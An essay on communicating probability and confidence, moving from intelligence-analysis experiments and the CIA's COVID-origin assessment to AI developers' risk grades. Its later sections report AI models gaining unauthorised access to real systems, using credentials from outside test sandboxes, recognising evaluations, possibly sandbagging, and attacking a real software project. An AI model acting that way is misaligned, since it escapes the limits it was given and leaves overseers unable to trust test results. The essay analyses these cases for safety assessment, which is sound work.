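These misreadings are hard to correct with better definitions. In *Probability and confidence* (Duke, 2023), 275 people in one experiment and 796 in another read intelligence judgments about three military operations, estimated the probabilities, and said whether they would approve or delay each operation. One group saw only words. A second also got a table of the numerical ranges the words stand for, a third got a table whose ranges varied with the analysts' confidence, and a fourth saw such ranges in the text itself. The numbers helped participants understand the likelihood words but not the confidence grades. Neither the width of the probability ranges participants gave nor their decisions reflected the grades correctly.

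### The CIA's judgment on COVID-19

In January 2025, the CIA released a new assessment, made "with low confidence", that a research-related origin of COVID-19 was "more likely than a natural origin" (The Washington Times, 2025). With only two possible origins, "more likely" could mean a probability barely above 50%. The Canadian news channel CP24 (2025) reported that the finding was not based on new intelligence, and explained that low confidence suggests the evidence is "deficient, inconclusive or contradictory".

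Headlines about the CIA's assessment of COVID's origin varied in how much of its uncertainty they included. The Associated Press headline for Klepper's *CIA now believes COVID most likely originated from a lab* (2025) continued "but has low confidence in its own finding". Fox 5 DC's *CIA says lab leak favored as likely COVID origin* (2025) included "likely" in the headline but gave the confidence level only in the text. The Daily Mail's headline, "CIA now says Covid DID come from Chinese lab", omitted both the likelihood and the confidence level. Science Feedback's *Did the CIA conclude that SARS-CoV-2 came from a Chinese lab?* rated that headline misleading and noted that the agency still considered both a lab origin and a natural origin plausible.

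By May, some official statements also omitted the doubt. According to FactCheck.org's *Trump Administration Incorrectly Claims Certainty About Origin of Coronavirus* (2025), President Trump's budget request stated that a lab origin "is now confirmed by several intelligence agencies". Three agencies favoured a lab origin, but only with low or moderate confidence, and as many as five others leaned towards a natural origin or were undecided.

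This case shows how easily people can drop a grade when they repeat someone else's judgment. It doesn't prove that anybody misunderstood the grade, since some of the people who left it out may have understood it and preferred a stronger claim.

The CIA's statement seems to break ICD 203's rule against putting confidence and likelihood in the same sentence. But splitting the statement might have made the headlines worse, because a confidence level in a separate sentence is even easier to leave out. Similarly, if a shuttle's makers write "the shuttle probably meets its target" and then "we have low confidence in this judgment", a newspaper can quote the first sentence alone. "The shuttle probably meets its target on dry roads, but nobody has tested it on ice" is harder to shorten misleadingly.

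### Sentences about the evidence

Some decision-makers use confidence levels well when they know the reasons for them. In *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, Friedman and Zeckhauser retell an episode from the memoir of Michael Hayden, a former CIA director. In 2007, analysts believed that a reactor in Syria was part of a nuclear weapons programme. Hayden had hardly any doubt either, but told President Bush he could offer the judgment only with low confidence, because nobody had found the other parts of such a programme. Bush decided this was not enough to justify an attack. He evidently did not take "low confidence" to mean that the reactor was probably harmless.

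Friedman and Zeckhauser think that a single grade mixes up several questions: how much reliable evidence there is, how far reasonable people disagree, and how much the estimate might change with further study. The answers can differ. For example, more study would hardly change an expert's estimate of the risk of a financial crisis in the next ten years, although the evidence is poor and experts disagree. By contrast, a few hundred test trips could greatly change the Design B engineers' estimate.

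To find out whether officials pay attention to such differences, the researchers gave three scenarios to 223 officers and civilian officials at the US National War College. In one, analysts estimate the chance that a rebel group is holding hostages in a certain compound. The researchers randomly varied the estimate (60% or 75%), how much reliable evidence the analysts had (little or a lot), how much they disagreed (significantly or hardly at all), and whether they thought further investigation could substantially change the estimate. The officials then rated, on a seven-point scale, how far they agreed with statements such as that decision-makers should gather more information before choosing.

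| Average agreement with gathering more information | Estimate could change | Estimate unlikely to change |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts disagree significantly | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| Analysts hardly disagree | 5.2 | 4.3 |

The officials were more willing to wait if they could learn something by waiting, at least when the analysts agreed. This is the right reaction to a case like design B.

Their reaction to disagreement is harder to defend. Disagreement among the analysts raised support for waiting by 0.7 points even when further study was unlikely to change the estimate. Waiting would not have resolved the disagreement, and the rebels might have moved the hostages in the meantime. Friedman and Zeckhauser consider this reaction a sensible way to handle uncertainty, but it also resembles the ambiguity aversion people show in Ellsberg's urn experiments. Information about confidence can make people hesitate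 even when they have no good reason to.

In another experiment, 1,000 online volunteers forecast political events and used five-point scales to rate their confidence on the same three questions. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time. In a quarter of the forecasts, two of the ratings were at least three points apart, a difference that a single grade of "moderate" would have hidden.

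The experiment with officials had no group that saw only a grade, so it can't show that sentences work better. Duke's third experiment, with 510 participants, comes closer to showing this. Telling participants the source of the analysts' uncertainty made their approval of an operation correspond better to the level of confidence. Duke had tried the same thing in the experiment with 796 participants but reports an improvement only for the third, so the result needs repeating.

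For a shuttle, such a sentence might read, "We expect one dangerous failure in a million trips, but we have not tested the brakes in freezing weather, and a month of winter tests could raise our estimate to one in 100." From this, the official learns why the estimate is in doubt and which tests could help resolve it.

### "80% sure" and "an 80% chance"

Everyday language offers a way to separate the two kinds of uncertainty. *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty* (Ülkümen, Fox and Malle, 2016) finds that people use statements of confidence mainly for epistemic uncertainty and statements of likelihood mainly for aleatoric uncertainty. ERIM's *Two Faces of Subjective Uncertainty*, the summary of a talk on this research, gives "I am 80% sure that…" as an example of epistemic uncertainty. "There is an 80% chance that…" fits aleatoric uncertainty better.

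An engineer could therefore say, "I am 90% sure that the chance of a dangerous failure is at most one in a million per trip." The sentence still contains two probabilities, but it uses "sure" for the engineer's knowledge and "chance" for the shuttle's behavior.

People sometimes describe epistemic uncertainty as if it were aleatoric. *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty* (Fox and Ülkümen, 2011) begins with President Obama's decision to raid the compound in Pakistan where Osama bin Laden was thought to live. Obama called it "a 55/45 situation", as if describing a bet, although bin Laden was either there or not. His advisers' estimates differed widely. According to Friedman and Zeckhauser, the head of the CIA's bin Laden team put the probability that he was there at 95%, and the agency's deputy director put it at 60%. An official who hears "an 80% chance" should therefore ask what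 kind of uncertainty the speaker means.

### Words, numbers and pictures

There is much stronger evidence on how to state a probability than on how to state the confidence in it. In 2009, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues showed people sentences from IPCC reports that contained terms such as "very likely". Some participants got no help, some could look the terms up in a table, and others saw the numbers next to the words. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, report that people came closest to the intended meaning when the numbers were in the sentence, and that later studies found the same in 24 countries and with the scale used by US intelligence agencies. According to the review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, the international participants also tended to underestimate high probabilities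 and overestimate low ones.

Mandel and Irwin then tested whether the words are needed. They analysed answers from 1,202 people in the United States and Canada, who read a made-up forecast about 1,000 civilians in danger. The forecast used NATO's scale, on which "likely" means 60–90% and "unlikely" means 10–40%.

| Format | Best estimates within the intended range | Answers of about 50% |
|---|---|---|
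| Word only | 40% | 37% |
| Word with range, e.g. "likely (60–90%)" | 69% | 9% |
| Range only | 69% | 6% |

The 40% in the top row comes from people who had seen the full NATO table just before they read the forecast. A random guess would have landed in the right range 30% of the time, so the word and the table together helped little. Adding the range made a large difference, but the word added nothing once readers had the range.

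Adding a word to a number can make readers misjudge a risk even more. Mandel and Irwin describe an experiment by Knapp and colleagues on the side effects of a cancer treatment. People overestimated the risk when they read only a frequency, such as "up to 1 in 10", but they overestimated it far more when the word "common" accompanied the frequency.

*Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) finds that words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than they convey a probability, and that numbers do the opposite. "A dangerous failure is unlikely" may sound like advice to approve the shuttle, which is not the engineers' decision. Organisations that insist on words could at least define them the way people already use them. *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (Ho, Budescu and colleagues, 2015)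 finds that readers understand scales defined this way better than the IPCC's scale.

Showing uncertainty visually has not yet solved the problem. Dhami, Witt and De Werd (2025), in *Visualizing versus verbalizing uncertainty in intelligence analysis*, asked 62 Dutch intelligence analysts and officer cadets to judge from a chart how likely various people were to belong to an insurgent group. Lines linked each person to the group and showed the probability either in English words or by how dark or thick the lines were.

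The words worked at least as well as the pictures. When participants saw the same line twice, they gave the same answer 84% of the time for words, 63% for darkness and 54% for thickness. Most took a darker or thicker line to mean a higher probability, but 19% took a darker line to mean a lower one. However, the charts had no key, which a shuttle manufacturer would presumably supply. The experiment also did not cover error bars or rows of icons, which psychologists have studied mainly in medicine.

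On the British scale, "remote chance" means 5% at most, but participants in the study by Dhami and colleagues gave a median answer of 30%, with individual answers ranging from 5% to 65%. They put "highly unlikely" at only 10%, although the scale assigns it a higher probability than "remote chance". The participants' first language was not English, which may explain part of this. But international regulators often work in English as a second language too, and an official who thinks a "remote chance" of a dangerous failure means 30% would have no reason to approve any shuttle.

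These results support writing the failure probability as a number. They don't show which number works best for safety claims, because the experiments used much higher probabilities. The rarest category on Dhami and colleagues' charts was 1–5%, and readers who can place 70% correctly may still not grasp the difference between one in 1,000 and one in a million. The studies of confidence mostly concern military decisions, so officials may react differently to a vehicle that will make thousands of trips.

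Designs A and B would make a good test because the correct answers are known. Researchers could describe both shuttles to officials in several formats: the predictive probability alone, the probability with "high" or "low" confidence, a limit with a degree of belief, and a sentence about what further tests might change. They would then ask which shuttle is more likely to fail on its next trip (practically a tie), which is more likely to complete 1,000 trips safely (B), and which the town should test further before buying a fleet (B). If 40% of officials got all three right with one format and 55% with another, about 170 officials per format would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

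## How AI developers state confidence about advanced models

Companies that build advanced AI models publish verbal grades for the risk that a model causes a catastrophe. Unlike Waymo, they have no record of failures to count. By the zero-failure rule, a developer that had released 30 models without a catastrophe could claim with 95% confidence only that at most about one model in ten causes one. Even that claim assumes the models are random draws from the same source, although each tends to be more capable than the last. Developers therefore rely heavily on tests, but the newest models often recognise when they are being tested.

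### What "low" has meant

Since 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has graded the risk from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. The first two grades in the table come from its 2025 announcement of a pilot report and its February *Risk Report* (2026). The April wording is from its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), and the last row quotes its system card (safety documentation) for Claude Fable 5.1, published with the model.

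| Date | Risk | Wording | Doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Misalignment | "very low, but not fully negligible" | Not stated separately |
| February 2026 | Sabotage by a model | "Very low but not negligible" | Not stated separately |
| February 2026 | New chemical or biological weapons | "Low risk, but with substantial uncertainty" | Stated separately |
| April 2026 | Misalignment | "very low, but higher than for previous models" | Not stated separately |
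| August 2026 and after | Misalignment | "low rather than very low" | Included in the grade |

The card says the last change "reflects our increased uncertainty", and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes the company as "less confident in this assessment" than before. Raising a grade because of uncertainty is reasonable, since a small chance of a much higher risk can raise the average risk a lot, as it does for design B. But someone who sees only the new grade can't tell whether the model became more dangerous or the developer became less sure. On biological weapons, the same card gives a judgment and separately states that Anthropic holds it "with some uncertainty".

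The extra doubt came from accidents in testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic first reported three incidents after searching about 141,000 transcripts, but that search had missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. Both the test set-up and the first search had failed in ways that nobody had allowed for, which is a good reason to be less sure of other results too.

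One-word grades are also easy to get wrong. Anthropic corrected the alignment risk grade in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from "low" to "very low". Either word would have looked plausible, so readers could hardly have spotted the mistake.

It is hard to work out what the words mean together. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) of August calls it "very unlikely" that a model has severe misalignment that affects its behaviour broadly and that nobody has noticed. If one does, the report considers it "somewhat likely" that safeguards would prevent a catastrophe. On the scale that US intelligence analysts use, "very unlikely" means 5–20% and "likely" means 55–80%. With those ranges, the chance of a catastrophe by this route would be between

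0.05 × 0.20 = 1% and 0.20 × 0.45 = 9%.

Few people would call 9% low, so Anthropic presumably has smaller numbers in mind, but readers have to guess them.

Outside reviewers have been better at separating the risk from the quality of the argument. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reviewed the February report's case that the risk from automated research was "very low". METR (2026) concluded that the report did not adequately support this claim. This criticism concerns the evidence, and the risk could still have been very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the August report that the risk of catastrophe was low, but says the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

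OpenAI and Google DeepMind mostly assess whether a model has reached a threshold of dangerous capability, which OpenAI calls "High" or "Critical" and Google DeepMind calls a "critical capability level". A company that is unsure may apply a label as a precaution. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had slowed work on its Astra model because it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. "High" can therefore mean that OpenAI has demonstrated the capability, or only that it can't rule it out. The label also describes what a model can do, so it doesn't give the probability that anyone will be harmed.

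### When the model recognises the test

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026), the model used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened test environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Anthropic again rated the risk from misalignment as low, but says the model's behaviour in the real world is harder to predict because it voiced suspicion of a test more often than other recent Claude models.

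Anthropic also looked for test awareness that the model did not state. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes the method. An investigator examines the model's internal activity with interpretability tools, and a judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the model treated the situation as a test and that this affected a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

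None of this changes the 3.1%, which is a count of what happened in the tests. It makes the step from the tests to real use less certain. Suppose, for illustration, that the model recognised 43% of the scenarios behind the 3.1% as tests. Then

0.031 = 0.43 × (failure rate in recognised tests) + 0.57 × (failure rate in the others).

If the model never failed in scenarios it recognised as tests, its failure rate in the other scenarios was 0.031 / 0.57 ≈ 5.4%. If it failed only in scenarios it recognised as tests, its failure rate in the others was zero. Its failure rate in real use could therefore be anywhere from 0 to 5.4%, assuming it never mistakes real use for a test and the scenarios otherwise resemble real use.

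That range is still useful, but it widens quickly as awareness rises. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, from December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reports that in 96% of cases, an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test. If the model in the example had recognised 96% of the scenarios, the upper limit would be 0.031 / 0.04 ≈ 78%. Considering the possibility of a test is much weaker than acting on it, so the 96% probably overstates the problem. More failure-free tests of the same kind would not narrow the range much, since the model would recognise most of them.

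A model that recognizes it is being tested can look safer or less safe than it is. Fortune (2025) reported that the testing company Apollo Research could not rule out that Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rate of deception was partly due to test awareness. O'Brien, in *Evaluation Awareness*, adds that a model may also deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities to appear less capable. By contrast, a model that mistakes a real network for a simulation may attack it because it treats the attack as harmless. Such a model would look worse in tests than in ordinary use.

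Awareness matters most for hidden goals, where developers have few failures to count. The August report supports "very unlikely" with four claims that are each no stronger than "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". They draw on experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to cause misalignment, the training of the current models and an alignment assessment. Separate pieces of evidence can add up in this way. Suppose the first three leave a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden goal. Such a model would pass the assessment 30% of the time, and a harmless one always would. After a pass, the chance of a hidden goal is

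(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) ≈ 7%.

If a dangerous model can recognise the assessment and so passes 90% of the time, a model that passes has about an 18% chance of being dangerous. The pass is then hardly any evidence that the model is safe. Test awareness could also undermine the evidence from earlier models, if they passed their assessments in the same way.

cheema complains that Anthropic offers little or no estimate of how awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, in either direction or size. This is the right complaint, because the share of recognised tests matters only if the model behaves differently in them. Anthropic's alignment researchers chose their main case studies in one project from transcripts in which the model did not mention a test. That helps only partly, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

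A better approach is to run the same scenarios in an ordinary version and a more realistic one, and compare the failure rates. About 750 scenarios of each kind would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates of 3% and 6%. The UK AI Security Institute did something similar after Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during one of the institute's tests. Its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. There is no sign that the model attacked in that scenario only because it thought no real person was involved, although it may not have believed the testers.

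### Seven components at 99.3% each

Barrett and colleagues tried to calculate confidence in a safety case for an advanced model. They used Assurance 2.0, which requires checking an argument's logic before estimating probabilities. The case's top claim is that releasing the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk, mainly because the model is not capable enough to help attackers. Nobody can test a model for kinds of attack that don't exist yet, so the developer promises to watch for new ones and take the model offline within seven days of an attack.

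That promise depends on three claims: monitoring detects every new kind of attack within one day, the developer updates the safety case within five more days, and it switches off the model within one day after that. Each claim needs evidence and a reason to think the evidence is relevant, which makes six components. For example, a successful shutdown drill shows little if managers would ignore the procedure in a real crisis. The seventh component is that the steps follow one another without delay.

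Barrett and colleagues gave these components made-up confidences between 60% and 90%. Multiplying them gives

0.6 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.8 ≈ 0.17.

Adding up the doubts instead gives a total of 150%, so the minimum confidence is zero. To be 95% confident in the whole fragment, a developer would need about 99.3% in each component, since

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95.

Adding the doubts gives almost the same requirement, because seven doubts of 0.7% total about 5%. A case with 100 such components would need about 99.95% confidence in each.

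These requirements are daunting, but not quite as general as they look. Multiplying the confidence in each component assumes that the components are independent, but the same team and budget may lie behind all three steps. If the doubts overlapped completely, 95% confidence in each component would be enough. Barrett and colleagues write that adding the doubts also assumes independence, but the minimum this gives is a Fréchet bound, which holds without that assumption. They also point out that a different argument, in which several separate lines of evidence support the same claim, could reach high confidence more easily.

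The weakest component is the claim that monitoring would detect every new kind of attack within a day, and a better calculation would not strengthen it. Conventional cyberattacks have sometimes gone unnoticed for many weeks, so the claim is hard to believe. Under Assurance 2.0, the developer should assess the risk from any doubt it accepts. Here the doubt is about attacks that nobody has imagined, and the monitoring was included because nobody could assess them. Barrett and colleagues suggest relying more on resilience, so that society could withstand an attack that the developer missed.

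### A panel of language models

To estimate the inputs to such a calculation, Barrett and colleagues adapted the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Their experts were 50 copies of GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, in 40 roles such as economist and policy analyst. The panel answered for up to five rounds and stopped early if the standard deviation of its estimates fell below 10 percentage points. The final average gave more weight to experts whose answers changed least between rounds.

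They first tried the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus that had appeared after the model's training data ended and whose answers were already known. The panel's probabilities were less extreme than those of the human forecasters and, on these questions, better calibrated. But calibration is only part of forecasting skill. If 40% of the events happened, a panel that gave every event a 40% probability would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help predict which ones would happen.

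The panel then estimated the probability that various objections to the cyber safety case were valid. It gave 67% to the objection that developers have incentives not to shut a model down, and 19% to the objection that models scheme and get around fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Over ten runs, the standard deviations were only 4 to 7 percentage points.

This makes the estimates reproducible, which Barrett and colleagues consider an important advantage over human judgment. It doesn't make them accurate, because copies of one model share its blind spots, as members of an ensemble can, and giving more weight to consistent answers also gives more weight to an expert who is consistently wrong. Some of the objections are also vague. The panel gave 69% to "Serious attacks may stay undisclosed", which is almost certainly true if "may" means "could possibly". A more capable model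 could improve the forecasts, but somebody would still have to write questions with definite answers. Barrett and colleagues expect that developers would use human experts for now, perhaps with help from AI.

### What executives need to see

The people who decide on a release may have little technical training. Barrett and colleagues recommend giving them a short text and a diagram that separately rates the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, scientific agreement and the calculated confidence. In their example, the calculated confidence is low even though a sound case would score well on the other three. They expect an executive to ask why, and think the question is justified.

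They also recommend defining "unacceptable risk" in the claim itself, for instance as more than a given chance of losses above a given sum. Claims should state risks in negative terms, because "a 10% chance of harm" makes people more careful than "a 90% chance of no harm". The assessor should add a signed statement explaining why the judgment is sound, which doubts the assessor explored and what evidence could prove the judgment wrong. People other than the designers should test the diagram on its intended readers in a randomised trial. Such a trial is sensible because pictures did no better than words when Dutch intelligence analysts had to read probabilities from a chart.

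The rating for scientific agreement should depend on whether assessors with different incentives, including outsiders, agree. The weight given to their agreement should depend on what they could see and publish. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that they worked only from the company's internal report and that Anthropic could veto publication. They add that Anthropic removed nothing and that none of their conclusions changed. For its review of the section on automated research, METR had much more non-public data and the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything. Agreement from a review on those terms should count for more.

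### What the rules ask for

AI developers have no equivalent of the standards for car electronics or aircraft software that specify how much assurance is enough. Barrett and colleagues also knew of no standard guidelines for assessing confidence, and recommended creating them.

Developers who sign the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, from July 2025, agree to estimate the probability and severity of serious harms, in numbers, words or a mixture. They are not asked for a confidence level, but they must leave a safety margin for uncertainty about the risks, the tests and the safeguards. They must also describe foreseeable conditions under which their reasons for calling a risk acceptable would no longer hold. This last requirement is probably the most useful to readers of a risk rating, because it could oblige a developer to write that "low" assumes the model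 behaves the same way when it doesn't recognise a test.

The second International AI Safety Report, published by an international group of experts in February 2026, reviews the science and does not recommend policies. It warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes testing before release less reliable.

### Numbers now, or false precision

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides its risk categories by "vibes". He thinks this usually leads to good decisions, and he tentatively accepts the "low" rating for misalignment. But he wants to know which results would have changed a decision. In one biology exercise with Mythos 5.2, for example, no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. If Anthropic had announced beforehand that a 5 would trigger stricter safeguards, outsiders could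 have checked its decision.

Numbers would also make some disagreements easier to see. One reviewer who puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and another who puts it at 3% might both accept "low", although the second sees 30 times as much risk. The February report is similarly ambiguous. It gives priority to forms of sabotage that could raise the likelihood of a global catastrophe by, for example, half, which would add 0.05 percentage points to a likelihood of 0.1% but five points to a likelihood of 10%.

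The case against giving numbers is that nobody knows how to produce good ones. Barrett and colleagues used the same seven inputs, all guesses, in two methods and got 17% from one and zero from the other. They cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, 13 of whom viewed numerical confidence negatively and only one positively. Barrett and colleagues agree with Bloomfield and Rushby that such figures are mainly useful for comparing arguments. A published "0.3% chance of catastrophe" would look like a measurement, and headline writers could leave out the doubt, as one did with the CIA's low confidence.

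A developer can make its confidence clearer by giving a range, or by stating the likelihood and the doubt separately. METR (2026) did the latter in its summary on Mythos 5.2, writing "We are uncertain, but think it's unlikely" that the model can fully automate AI research. The sentence would be clearer still with a number for "unlikely" and a note of what could change the estimate.

The objection of false precision is also much weaker for events that happen often enough to check. Anthropic planned to publish a risk report every three to six months. Each report could give the probability that somebody will discover another case of unauthorised access before the next report, or that a realistic version of a test will at least double the failure rate. If five developers each published two reports a year with ten such forecasts in each, there would be 100 outcomes to check after the first year.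 An outside body would have to judge the outcomes, since a developer could otherwise improve its score by not looking for incidents. Bad forecasts of small incidents would be a strong reason to distrust a developer that rates the risk of a catastrophe as "low", though good forecasts would not prove that it can judge that risk.
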